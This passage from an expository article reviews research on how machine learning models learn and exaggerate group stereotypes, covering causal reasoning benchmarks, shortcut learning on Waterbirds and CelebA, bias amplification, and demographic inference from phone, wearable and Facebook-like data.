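Experiments are the most direct remedy. If a coin toss decides who gets training, neither group membership nor motivation affects the assignment. In world one, the people assigned to training would succeed twice as often as the rest, and in world two they would do no better. Data from varied conditions can also help tell the two worlds apart. In a region where 80% of group B has had training, B's success rate would be 60% in world one and 40% in world two. This comparison is weaker than an experiment because it assumes that nothing else important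 differs between the regions.

Text can also state causes outright. A clinical trial report gives the result of an intervention, and a history book may explain that a group's members couldn't enter a profession until a certain date. A language model can learn from both. But people also write that a group is poor because its members are lazy, and a model trained to predict text learns to reproduce that claim too.

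### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt proved that any sufficiently adaptable agent must have learned a causal model. An agent here is any system that sees some facts about its environment and makes a decision that earns a score. Someone intervenes on the environment by fixing a variable, shifting its value or adding noise to it, and tells the agent what has changed. The agent must then decide well without further training. Its regret is how far its expected score falls short of the best possible one.

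The two worlds give an idea of the proof. Imagine an agent that bets at even odds on whether a randomly chosen member of B will succeed. At a success rate of 40%, it should bet on failure. Now suppose that everyone will receive training with probability p, and that otherwise nothing changes. In world one the chance of success becomes:

0.4 × (1 − p) + 2/3 × p

This passes 50% when p reaches 0.375, so an optimal agent switches its bet there, whereas in world two it never switches. Someone who sees only the bets can therefore tell which world the agent is prepared for. They can also calculate from the switching point that training everyone would raise B's success rate to two-thirds. The proof uses such switching points to reconstruct the causal diagram, with its probabilities, for all the variables that influence the score.

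If the agent is only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate. While the regret is small, the errors grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be missing from the reconstruction. Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model has what it needs to find good decisions after such changes. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had an unfamiliar treatment. To judge their risks without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

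The conditions are demanding because the agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment. The theorem covers almost all decision tasks, but not all. The original proof applies only to decisions that don't alter the environment, such as predictions, but *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) lists later work that extends it to decisions that do. The theorem also doesn't imply that ordinary training produces an agent that can cope with all these interventions. If the training data fit world one and world two equally well, no agent can learn from them how to respond correctly when everyone gets training.

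The theorem doesn't apply to a hiring model that only has to predict outcomes in records like those it learned from, because that model never has to adapt. Causal knowledge wouldn't necessarily stop it from stereotyping either. The model could correctly represent applicants' training as the cause of the gap and still mark down every member of B, using group membership as a proxy for the unrecorded training.

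### Tests of causal reasoning in language models

*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which language models performed close to chance at inferring causation from correlations. Newer models do much better on clearly stated problems. For example, if a car has stopped and either a flat battery or an empty tank could be the cause, finding that the battery is flat makes an empty tank less likely. People tend to give this kind of evidence too little weight. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) found that most language models give it more weight than people do, and that most also avoid the common human error of treating the two causes as linked before anyone knows whether the car has stopped.

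Models can be good at answering causal questions and still fail to recognise when the data can't answer one. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested twelve models on invented stories with tables of data from hidden causal models. Every model recovered the causal diagram from the story. The most common reasoning error was to claim that the data could reveal an effect when they couldn't. Models that answered nearly all the answerable questions correctly still abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones. GPT-6 Astra was best at these judgements. On the more realistic of two exams, it passed 96% of the tasks that had a right-or-wrong answer, including those where the right answer was to abstain.

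Telling the two worlds apart is this kind of unanswerable question if the records contain only group and success. A good response would show what *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) calls causal caution. It would say that the evidence doesn't establish a cause, name specific obstacles such as confounding or selection, and propose further checks, such as an experiment.

Models that can run their own experiments can test whether a correlation is causal, but they don't always do this well. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) asked language models to diagnose and repair simulated production systems, each with about 25 controls and a limit of 15 experiments. The researchers assigned the controls' causal roles at random, so background knowledge was little help, and the observational data were often misleading. To pass, a model had to find a fix that worked and also explain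 the cause. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. On separate questions that specified which causal relation to examine, nine of the 17 models tested scored at least 96% with at least one version of the software that ran them.

A simple script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them found nearly as many working fixes as the best model, so correlations can be a good source of hypotheses to test. But no model repaired more than 6% of the systems in which two independent causes each explained part of the loss. This matters for social questions because unequal training and prejudiced customers can easily contribute to the same gap.

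In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied how models judge unfamiliar groups. They described two fictional animal communities, one with 18 good and 8 bad acts and the other with 9 good and 4 bad, and asked which community a teammate should come from. The proportion of good acts is the same in both. Human participants chose the smaller community more than 40% of the time, while most of the nine models, which ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, chose it significantly less often. The researchers take this as evidence of an illusory link between the larger group and good behaviour. However, someone who knows nothing else about the groups has a sound reason to favour the larger one slightly, because 26 acts are better evidence of a good record than 13, and even a slight preference can produce the same answer every time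 when the choice is forced.

Tests that use real social groups bear more directly on stereotypes. In *BiasCause*, Xie, Yin and colleagues (2025) had four models from 2024 answer questions and draw the causal diagram behind each answer. Some questions gave only a first name and asked for a suitable job. The correct response was that a name doesn't determine this, but three of the four models gave it at most 1% of the time. In roughly half of the wrong answers, the diagram ran from the name to a gender or race and from there to the job. Other questions asked which group was more likely to do something, such as care for elderly parents, and the best model answered only 14% of them acceptably. Those results are harder to interpret, because a model can correctly answer that women do more of this work without treating being a woman as the cause.

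*Talent or Luck?* (2025) compares how strongly models attribute the successes and failures of different groups to effort and ability rather than to luck and task difficulty. Outcomes alone give a model no grounds for attributing one group's failures to low ability and another's to bad luck.

*CausalDS* and *ACED* test the newest and most capable models on invented systems with known causes. The causes of real group differences are rarely known for certain, and a routine request to rank job applicants doesn't mention causes. A model could do well on both tests and still recommend a job based on a person's name, and neither test measures how often that happens.

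## Which correlations models prefer and when they exaggerate them

Several correlations in a training set may each predict the label, and minimising error doesn't favour the one the developers meant the model to use. In Bell and Wang's example, photographs usually show cows in green pastures and camels in deserts, so a model can tell the animals apart fairly well by background colour. It will then tend to mistake a cow on sand for a camel. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut, meaning that it is easy to learn and predicts the label in training but fails when conditions change.

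### Why the easy feature wins

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's internal values in many small steps, each in a direction that reduces the error. In the usual method for yes-or-no labels, each example influences the adjustment in proportion to the gap between its label (1 for yes, 0 for no) and the model's current predicted probability of "yes".

Suppose a network trains on 100 photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, and the background (water or land) matches the bird in 95 of them. The bird's shape always gives the right answer, but the network learns background colour quickly and needs many steps to learn shape. At the start, the network gives each label a probability of 50%, so each photograph pushes it towards learning shape with a strength of 0.5, for a total of 50. Once it has learned the background, it gives a probability of 95% to the bird type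 that matches the background. The 95 typical photographs now push with a strength of only 0.05 each and the five exceptions with 0.95 each, so the total push towards learning shape falls to 9.5.

Learning the shortcut has removed about four-fifths of the pressure to learn anything better. Half of the rest comes from five pictures, which a large network can memorise. The tendency of networks to learn simple patterns first is called simplicity bias.

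Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training pictures show waterbirds on land. They also trained a model on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, to tell blond hair from dark. Hair colour correlates with gender in CelebA, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men. A model could misclassify every blond man and still be right more than 99% of the time, so the researchers split each dataset into four groups and also reported accuracy for the group with the worst result.

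The table gives accuracy on new pictures after ordinary training, which minimises average error. The last of its four rows comes from *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023).

| Ordinary training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to the end | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% | 94.6% | 25.0% |
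| Strong penalty on large internal values | 95.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| 2023 study | 98.1% | 70.7% | 95.3% | 44.9% |

The fully trained models got at least 99.9% of the training pictures right even in the worst group. They had fitted the exceptions, but much of what they learned from them didn't carry over to new pictures. The penalty made it harder to fit every picture, and training accuracy for the worst group fell to only 35.7% on Waterbirds. The training data contained enough information to do better, because a method that minimised the worst group's error reached 86.0% accuracy for that group on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA.

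The low scores after early stopping fit the idea that networks learn the easy cue first, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this, and a barely trained model may also favour whichever label is more common. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) offer further evidence in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*. They ranked held-out pictures by a trained model's error on each and found that, in both datasets, the exceptions to the correlation were concentrated among the largest errors.

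*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) still tests methods on both datasets, and on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels. In its tests, changing the mix of species within the rare group lowered the worst-group accuracy of most methods, so a good score on the standard test may not carry over to a different mix.

CelebA fits the shortcut explanation less neatly than Waterbirds does. Hair colour is not a difficult feature to learn, and it isn't obvious that a network would learn gender more easily. The model may instead use gender because lighting makes some hair ambiguous. A model trained to minimise error would then rely partly on the average for the person's gender, as the employer did with a noisy test score. Under either explanation, the model stereotypes individual men as dark-haired, though it is hard to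 name a resulting harm.

### How 60% becomes 100%

Bias amplification means that the link between a group and a trait is stronger in a model's vectors or outputs than in its training data. It can happen even when the model has learned the right probabilities.

Suppose the cook is a woman in 60% of the cooking scenes in a training set, and a new picture shows only a pair of gloved hands stirring a pot. The best estimate of the probability that this cook is a woman is 60%. If the model has to give the most likely answer, it outputs "woman" for every picture like this one, which exaggerates the 60% in the data to 100%. Scoring by accuracy rewards this, since always answering "woman" is right 60% of the time, while answering "woman" for a random 60% of the pictures and "man" for the rest would be right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

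Most pictures contain some information about the cook's gender beyond the activity itself. If 60 of 100 cooking pictures show women, and half of the 100 pictures show the cook clearly, the model can label those 30 women and 20 men correctly. It labels the other 50 cooks as women too, so it labels 80% of all the cooks as women. The exaggeration shrinks as the pictures get clearer, and it disappears if the model reports a 60% probability for the unclear pictures instead of choosing an answer.

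*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) measured amplification in two image-recognition systems. One named the activity in a photograph and who or what played each part in it, using about 60,000 pictures and 212 activities from the imSitu dataset. The other listed the objects in a picture and the gender of the person, using 66 kinds of object from the MS-COCO dataset. Both systems scored combinations of labels, so they could learn directly that "cooking" and "woman" often go together.

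For each activity or object, the researchers calculated the share of pictures with a woman or a man:

share of women = pictures with the activity and a woman / pictures with the activity and either a woman or a man

For each activity, they then subtracted a gender's share in the training data from its share in the model's predictions for new pictures. Women were the cooks in about 67% of the training pictures of cooking and 84% of the predictions. (The paper's summary instead gives the gaps between women's and men's shares, 33% and 68%.) For "serving", the men's share fell from 40% in training to 12% in the predictions.

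These were striking cases, but on average the share of the more common gender rose by 5.0 percentage points for activities and 3.6 for objects, and fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification. The increases were larger, at 7.2 and 8.1 points, where one gender already appeared in more than 70% of the pictures. The link between men and keyboards, which isn't a recognised stereotype, also grew by more than 10 points. The activity system was weak, scoring about 24% on its main accuracy test, so it often had little information to use except which labels tend to occur together.

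The formula can mislead because it compares only totals, not the predictions for each picture. If 100 cooking pictures show 60 women and 40 men, the same ratio as in the training data, a model that mistakes ten women for men and ten men for women gets a fifth of the people wrong but shows no amplification. Another model might get everyone's gender right but fail to recognise that 20 of the men are cooking. Its predicted cooks are then 60 women and 20 men, or 75% women, so it shows 15 points of amplification. And if the new pictures contain a higher share of women than the training set did, even a perfect model will appear to amplify.

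Later work found that amplification depends on how engineers build and train the model. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) found that large models could amplify bias, but models with too few internal values, or too strong a penalty on them, could amplify it even more. This resembles the Waterbirds result, where the penalty hurt the worst group. Models trained on very small or very large datasets appeared to amplify bias less, and the amount of amplification could change greatly during training. It was only weakly related to overconfidence, meaning that a model's stated probabilities are too extreme. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) gives a mathematical account of how such design choices interact with properties of the data, including unequal group sizes and label errors.

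### Why people exaggerate differences between groups

Forcing a model to choose one answer exaggerates whatever is most common, whereas human stereotypes often exaggerate a trait that few members of the group have. For example, Irish people are stereotyped as red-haired, but only about 10% of them have red hair.

Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, explain this with an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A trait is representative of a group if it is much more common there than in a comparison group:

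representativeness = P(trait | group) / P(trait | comparison group)

The higher this ratio, the more easily the trait comes to mind, and the more people overestimate how common it is. In one version of the model, people multiply each trait's true share by its ratio raised to a power θ, then rescale the results so they add up to 100%. At θ = 0 their beliefs are accurate, and a higher θ means more distortion.

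The stereotype that Floridians are elderly illustrates this. The table uses the 2010 census figures that Bordalo and colleagues give and shows the resulting beliefs for two values of θ.

| Age | Florida | United States | Ratio | Believed share in Florida, θ = 1 | Believed share in Florida, θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 24.0% | 26.9% | 0.89 | 21.0% | 15.0% |
| 20–44 | 31.7% | 33.6% | 0.94 | 29.3% | 23.5% |
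| 45–64 | 27.0% | 26.4% | 1.02 | 27.1% | 25.5% |
| 65 and over | 17.4% | 13.1% | 1.33 | 22.6% | 36.0% |

People aged 65 and over are the smallest age group in Florida but have the highest ratio. At θ = 3, people perceive this group as the largest. A model forced to guess a Floridian's age band from these figures would always say 20–44, so it would exaggerate a different group from the one people exaggerate.

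In this account, a stereotype has a "kernel of truth" because it starts from a real difference between groups. It also depends on which group is used for comparison. The Irish seem red-haired compared with other Europeans, but being Catholic is more distinctive when they are compared with the Scots.

To test the effect of the comparison group, the researchers showed 301 people a picture of 25 cartoon girls beside 25 cartoon boys for 15 seconds. Thirteen of the girls wore purple T-shirts and 12 wore green. Some participants saw boys with the same mix of colours, while for others the boys wore blue instead of green, which made green distinctive of girls. When asked for a group's most common colour, 35% wrongly chose the rarer one if it wasn't distinctive and 46% if it was. Results varied considerably across the team's experiments, but the pooled effect for designs like this one was similar,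 about 9 percentage points.

Survey data also showed that Americans exaggerate the differences between Democrats and Republicans, and do so more where the ratio predicts it. The evidence on race and gender is mixed. Many studies that Bordalo and colleagues review found roughly accurate beliefs, while others found that people overestimated or underestimated the real differences.

### Whether language models exaggerate too

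A model's estimate of a group difference can match the data, exaggerate a real difference, or invent one that doesn't exist. If 60% of one group and 50% of another hold some opinion, a model that estimates 60% and 50% matches the data, and one that estimates 90% and 20% exaggerates the difference. If 55% of both groups hold the opinion, a model that estimates 90% and 20% invents a difference. Reversing the direction of a real difference also counts as inventing one.

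Whether a model counts as exaggerating a difference between groups depends on the data it is compared with. Tests of language models usually compare their answers with surveys of real people, because it is hard to count every relevant statement in the training text. If that text already exaggerates a difference, a model could reproduce it accurately and still exaggerate relative to the population. Such tests can therefore reveal a stereotype without showing that the model amplified its training data.

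Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, applied the kernel-of-truth idea to six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. They used ten questions from a US election survey in which people placed themselves on a scale, for instance from 1 for government health insurance to 7 for private insurance. People also said where they thought each party stood, and the researchers put that question to the models. They summarised the exaggeration with a number γ:

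predicted Republican position = Republican average + γ × (Republican average − Democratic average)

Suppose Republicans average 4.5 and Democrats 3.5. A γ of 0 gives the correct Republican average of 4.5, and a γ of 1 gives 5.5. The average γ was 0.44 for people and between 0.59 and 1.66 for the models, so every model exaggerated more than people did. γ varied widely between questions. On a separate questionnaire about moral values, the models exaggerated less, and Llama 3 8B understated the differences. A party may take more extreme positions than its supporters, so some of the apparent exaggeration may not be an error, though that applies equally to the human guesses.

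This is better evidence of exaggeration than of the mechanism Bordalo and colleagues propose. Jeoung and colleagues calculated how far the predictions shifted towards the most representative answers. But their measure is positive whenever a prediction overshoots in the expected direction, so it can't show that models exaggerate more where the ratio is higher.

Companies and researchers have begun using language models in place of survey respondents, which makes exaggerated group differences a practical problem. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the demographic profiles of real respondents and asked how each person would answer questions from a US survey and a survey of values in 63 countries. No model predicted individual answers better than a simple table of the most common answer among people with similar demographics.

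The models also greatly exaggerated how well group membership predicts attitudes. Among Americans, political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles, but in the models' answers they explained 60% to 69%. For confidence in banks, the figure was about 1.5% among Americans and up to 67% in the models' answers.

Making a model choose a single answer could account for some of the exaggeration, because a model that always gives a group's most likely answer removes the variation within the group. Chen and colleagues therefore also asked for a probability for each answer. This brought the overall spread of answers much closer to the real one, but the models still exaggerated group differences. For Sonnet 4.6 on the US survey, the share of variation explained was typically 8 percentage points too high with single answers and 10 points too high with probabilities. Larger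 models did no better than smaller ones on this measure.

Some of the differences barely existed among real respondents. People with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, while Sonnet 4.6's answers differed by 74. In 28% of its comparisons on the international survey, Sonnet 4.6 turned a real gap of at most 10 points into one of at least 25. It placed the wrong group highest in half of the US comparisons and 72% of the international ones.

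*Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg, 2026) looked for invented differences between groups that in reality barely differed. The researchers showed people abstract art and inkblots and asked what came to mind. Other participants predicted what two contrasting groups would see, such as men and women or Republicans and Democrats. GPT-4o mini and a small Llama model did both tasks. The researchers then had a language model guess, from the words alone, which group the words belonged to. Guessing at random would be right 50% of the time.

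GPT-4o mini, acting as the judge, correctly identified the group from people's own interpretations 49% to 60% of the time, depending on the pair of groups. Its accuracy rose to between 65% and 78% when it judged people's predictions about the groups, and to between 85% and almost 100% when it judged GPT-4o mini's predictions. The researchers conclude that people exaggerate stereotypes and models "hallucinate" them, partly because the content of the models' predictions had little connection with what people in those groups saw.

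The contrast between people and models may be less sharp than it appears. People's predictions also described differences that were barely present in the real interpretations. The instructions falsely told participants that research had found significant differences between the groups, and the models received the same prompts, so both were encouraged to invent differences. A language model used as the judge may also recognise another model's stereotypes more easily than a person's. Using Llama as the judge narrowed the gap for some pairs of groups, but for every pair it still identified the group more often from either model's predictions than from people's.

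## Inference from phones, wearables and online behaviour

A model can learn about groups such as unemployed people or 70-year-olds from phone logs and watch recordings only through differences in behaviour, because these records do not include the owner's employment status or age.

### From coordinates to a risk score

The depression study by Adler and colleagues had 650 participants, who each contributed six two-week samples of phone data, for a total of 3,900. The study oversampled people with symptoms, so 46% of the samples counted as depressed.

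Some of the model's features describe a person's movement patterns. Location entropy measures how evenly people spread their time over the places they visit. It is zero for someone who never leaves home, about 0.69 for someone who splits the day equally between two places, and higher for an equal split among more. Circadian movement measures how closely a person's location follows a 24-hour cycle, so it is higher for a commuter with fixed hours than for a nurse on rotating shifts.

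The researchers evaluated the random forest's risk scores using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the share of all possible pairs of one depressed and one healthy sample in which the depressed one has the higher score. If two depressed samples score 0.6 and 0.4 and two healthy ones score 0.5 and 0.3, the depressed one scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Over 100 repetitions with different splits of the participants, the median AUC was 0.55.

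A single AUC may not show which people a model ranks wrongly. In a simulated example from Adler and colleagues, a model scores depressed people above healthy people within each age group, but scores every healthy younger person above every depressed older person. The AUC is 1 within each age group but only 0.75 overall. They therefore also compared healthy members of each group with depressed people outside it, and depressed members with healthy people outside it.

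The model's errors followed social circumstances. In four comparisons, it rated the depressed person as the greater risk less than half the time, which is worse than chance. It ranked healthy samples from unemployed participants below depressed samples from everyone else in only 38% of pairs. For healthy people with family incomes under $20,000, the figure was 42%. The model also tended to underrate the risk for depressed people in comfortable circumstances. It ranked depressed participants with jobs above healthy participants without jobs in 43% of pairs, and depressed participants from families earning $100,000 or more above healthy participants from other income groups in 45%.

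Real differences in the rate of depression could produce part of this pattern, because a model that had learned only group averages would rank every member of a high-risk group above everyone else. A group's rate of depression was sometimes, but not always, related to these errors. Among healthy participants, being unemployed rather than employed raised the predicted risk by 0.03 after the researchers controlled for age, sex, race, income and insurance. Even a shift this small can change the order of many pairs of people, because the researchers had adjusted the scores to match observed rates of depression, and a weak model adjusted in this way gives most people a score near the average.

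### When the same behaviour means different things

Adler and colleagues suspected that the model did badly because the same behaviour was associated with depression in some groups and with good health in others. To check, they estimated the link between each feature and depression separately for each group. The table uses some of their estimates to show how the odds of depression (the number of depressed samples for each healthy one) change when a feature rises by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between samples.

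| Feature | Group with lower odds | Change | Group with higher odds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning phone use | Aged 18 to 25 (60 people) | −54% | Aged 65 to 74 (22 people) | +82% |
| Regular daily movement | Employed (401) | −15% | On disability (72) | +55% |
| Time spread over more places | Family income $60,000 to $99,999 (161) | −29% | Family income under $20,000 (98) | +42% |
| Time spent travelling | Insured (603) | −14% | Uninsured (43) | +38% |

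The model mostly followed the pattern in the second column, treating morning phone use, regular movement and time spent travelling as signs of lower risk. Younger participants used their phones more in the morning than older ones, so this rule tended to lower the scores of younger participants as a group and raise those of older ones.

Suppose a study has 800 people with jobs and 200 on disability benefits, and half of each group move about on a regular schedule. Among people with jobs, depression affects 30% of those with regular movement and 50% of those without it. Among people on disability benefits, it affects 70% of those with regular movement and 50% of those without it. When the groups are combined, depression affects 190 of the 500 people with regular movement (38%) and 250 of the other 500 (50%). Because most people in the data have jobs, a model that cannot distinguish the two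 groups will treat regular movement as a sign of lower depression risk for everyone. Among people on disability benefits, it will give lower risk scores to those with regular movement, even though they are depressed more often.

The same model would give a healthy person a score of 50% if their days had become irregular because they had just lost their job and no longer commuted. A depressed office worker who still catches the same train each morning would score 38%. If most unemployed people have irregular days, the model will rank them higher as a group. It therefore applies an association between unemployment and depression to individuals, even though it has no variable for employment.

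The reversals have plausible explanations. Adler and colleagues suggest that younger people may use their phones for entertainment and company, while older people use them more for necessary tasks. For someone on a low income, a day of travel may mean dealing with government offices. The data come from 2019 to 2021, and a low-paid essential worker who moved about a lot during the pandemic may have been travelling to a job with a high risk of infection. The same movement could mean something different in an ordinary year. The researchers think it less likely that the groups answered the questionnaire differently, because earlier studies had found that the questionnaire works similarly across these groups.

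The individual figures are less certain than the general pattern. Only 22 people were aged 65 to 74, and their data are compatible with anything from a 7% rise in the odds to a tripling. With a few dozen features and about two dozen groups, chance will also produce some reversals. The results for movement are harder to dismiss as chance because the sign flips in the same direction for low income, disability and lack of insurance, although many of the same people may belong to all three groups. None of these estimates shows that the behaviour causes or prevents depression.

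### Results from other datasets

Other studies have also found that models perform poorly in mixed populations. *OAK-Mind* (2026), which proposes a way of detecting changes in mental health with language models, cites earlier work in which depression predictions from GPS data were much worse in a large, varied sample than in a smaller group of students. *PULSE* (2026), a paper on sensing and mood, describes a test of 18 algorithms on four datasets from GLOBEM, an open platform for comparing depression detectors. Algorithms trained on one dataset often performed close to chance on another. Models that inferred mood across several countries also performed poorly unless researchers adapted them to each country.

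*Illuminating the Unseen* (Zhang, Das Swain and colleagues, 2024) re-ran eight published depression detectors on the GLOBEM data to look for unequal errors. The data came from about 500 students at one institution, who carried phones and wore Fitbits for ten weeks in the spring terms of 2018 to 2021. The study measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a detector's accuracy on depressed students and its accuracy on other students. Six detectors scored between 50% and 61% on every dataset, where 50% is chance. The other two scored between 67% and 83%.

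All eight detectors had unequal error rates between groups for at least some of the attributes tested, which included gender, race, sexual orientation, being an immigrant and being the first in one's family to attend college. The more accurate detectors tended to have fewer gaps. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent pattern as to which detectors treated the groups fairly. These results support Adler and colleagues' finding that errors differ between groups, but they do not replicate the particular reversals in that study.

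The two studies also suggest different effects of the pandemic. Adler and colleagues thought it might have made movement mean something different for poorer workers. Zhang and colleagues found the fewest gaps in the data from spring 2020, and suggest that the upheaval may have overshadowed other differences between students. Both explanations are guesses made after seeing the results. The pandemic also probably affected students at one institution more uniformly than adults across the United States.

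When Zhang and colleagues gave one of the better detectors each student's first-generation status, the gap between first-generation students and others disappeared, but the change appeared to make the detector less fair by gender and sexual orientation.

In a second experiment, with 23 school pupils, they found no gender gap in a model that predicted engagement in class from wristband and weather data. The model was less accurate for pupils who felt too hot or too cold. The average squared error for emotional engagement was 0.63 when pupils were comfortable, 0.74 when they wanted the room warmer and 0.82 when they wanted it cooler. With so few pupils the result is tentative, but it suggests that errors can depend on conditions in the room as well as on the pupils themselves.

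Personalised models are an alternative to a pooled rule, since each person's behaviour then only has to be consistent with itself. Adler and colleagues raised the AUC from 0.55 to 0.68 by personalising their models. But a model that used no phone data and simply repeated each person's first questionnaire result scored above 0.80. Most of the gain from personalisation may therefore come from knowing who was depressed at the start.

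### What wearable models encode about their users

A model can infer from watch data that the wearer is a woman. This inference about group membership can be accurate, and it may invade her privacy. Stereotyping begins when the model attributes a trait to her because of that membership, such as predicting that she will be inactive because women in the training data were less active. That prediction can be wrong even when the model has identified her group correctly. There is now very strong evidence that large models trained on wearable data can infer group membership.

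In *Beyond Sensor Data*, Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025) trained an Apple model on 2.5 billion hours of data from 162,000 people. The model takes a week of hourly values for 27 quantities, including steps, heart rate and walking speed, and compresses them into a representation. They trained it to produce similar representations for different weeks from the same person and dissimilar ones for weeks from different people. Simple linear models, known as probes, fitted to these representations could tell men from women with an AUC of 0.999 and estimate age to within 3.7 years on average. Some of this accuracy may be circular, because Apple's software uses the wearer's age and sex to calculate some of the inputs.

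A model that uses only movement avoids that problem. *Learning Human Health and Diseases from 24-hour Wrist Movement* (Wang, McGagh and colleagues, 2026) describes Sensori, which learns from raw acceleration measured ten times a second. The researchers trained it on British and Chinese data, partly by hiding stretches of the day and partly by the same method of matching days from one person. They then fitted a probe for sex on British participants only and applied it unchanged to people in all four studies. The AUC was 0.996 and 0.988 in the two British studies, 0.969 in China and 0.976 in the United States. With a single day of data, the AUC was 0.995.

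The average and spread of people's acceleration, which measure how much they moved, predicted sex with an AUC of only 0.54 to 0.64. Most of the information about sex must therefore lie in the pattern of movement rather than the amount. Sensori probably picks up this information because it was trained to recognise when data from different days came from the same person, and encoding traits that stay constant, such as sex, age and build, helps with that task.

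Developers often welcome a model's ability to infer protected attributes. Erturk and colleagues compared nine combinations of model designs by how well the resulting representations predicted age, because age is related to many health conditions. They regard the ability to recover age and sex as a check that a representation is good. That is reasonable for estimating heart risk, but it also means that the selection process favours models that encode a protected attribute well, whatever the models are later used for.

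Income is harder to test because few of these datasets record it, but there is indirect evidence. Narayanswamy and colleagues used a probe on Google's SensorFM to identify people who were working, with an AUC of 0.91, and people covered by Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, with an AUC of 0.81. Age probably accounts for part of the first result, since retired people have different routines, and disability can also qualify someone for Medicaid. Both results still show that data from a watch contain a fair amount of information about economic position, though not a direct measure of income.

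Phone location can be used to infer poverty more directly. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of methods for estimating poverty, describes how researchers infer where people live from the mast their phones use most at night, combine phone records by area, and train models to predict household survey results from them. They can then estimate poverty in places with no survey. The aim is benign, but a lending or insurance model could use the same features as proxies for income.

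Keeping the raw recordings private is not enough to prevent such inferences. *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident* (2026) considers systems that recognise people by their behaviour, such as how their eyes move in a virtual reality headset. An attacker who can run the recognition model needs only a reference set of people whose gender or age is known to train a probe on the model's representations of these people and apply it to strangers. Because developers build these systems to work for people who were not in the training data, the probe may well work for strangers too.

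Conventional methods can recover demographics without a large neural network. In *OpenMHC*, Schuetz, Bai and colleagues (2026) released a dataset from a US-led heart study of 11,894 iPhone users, 77% of them male, and rebuilt models from Apple and Google to test on it. A conventional method using 495 hand-made features predicted demographics best, though its lead over the rebuilt Google model was small. For medical conditions, no method beat a simple linear model given age, sex, body-mass index and basic activity statistics. Much of a complicated model's success at predicting disease may therefore come from information that people could provide by answering two or three questions.

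An earlier version of the same heart study, *Uncovering Bias in Personal Informatics* (Yfantidou, Sermpezis and colleagues, 2023), is a clear example of attributing a trait to people because of their group membership. The researchers trained a neural network to predict each person's steps for the next day from the previous 48 hours of data, as an app might do to set an exercise goal. Participants with diabetes were less active on average than those without. The researchers then retrained the network's last layer separately for each group, such as people with and without diabetes.

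The tailored version gave only low activity goals to people with diabetes, including those who were already active. The model had each person's step counts for the previous two days, which should have mattered far more than a diagnosis. Tailoring a model to a group is often called personalisation, but here it made the predictions less specific to each person. If users took the low goals seriously, the goals could also discourage people who had exceeded the average.

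Removing protected attributes from the general model did not make it unbiased either, since step counts carry information about gender, age and weight. The counts also depend partly on the device. In the heart study, 46% of men but only 28% of women had any data from a watch. A phone misses steps when its owner leaves it on a desk, so some of the apparent difference in activity between men and women may come from the devices they own. A model trained on those counts cannot separate the two effects.

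### Likes and recommendations

People leave similar traces online. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, studied the Facebook likes of more than 58,000 volunteers. They arranged the likes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each page, then compressed each row into 100 numbers based on which pages tended to be liked together. They used these numbers in simple regression models to predict each person's answers to questionnaires and tests.

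"Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior" (2013) reported how well a model could predict personal traits from Facebook likes. The AUC was 0.95 for distinguishing Black from White Americans, 0.93 for men and women, 0.88 for gay and straight men, and 0.85 for Democrats and Republicans. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked explicitly gay pages, so the model relied mostly on weaker clues. One of the best predictors of a high score on an intelligence test was liking a page about curly fries. The page may have spread by chance among friends who resembled each other. In that case, the link would not show that intelligence is related to liking curly fries, and it might disappear within a year.

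News reports often presented these AUC figures as the percentage of people classified correctly, which makes the models sound more accurate than they are. A model with an AUC of 0.88 might correctly flag 80% of gay men while wrongly flagging 20% of straight men. In a town with 50 gay men and 950 straight men, it would flag 40 gay men and 190 straight men, so more than four in five of the men it flagged would be straight. In a country that punishes homosexuality, being flagged could put a man in danger whether or not he is gay.

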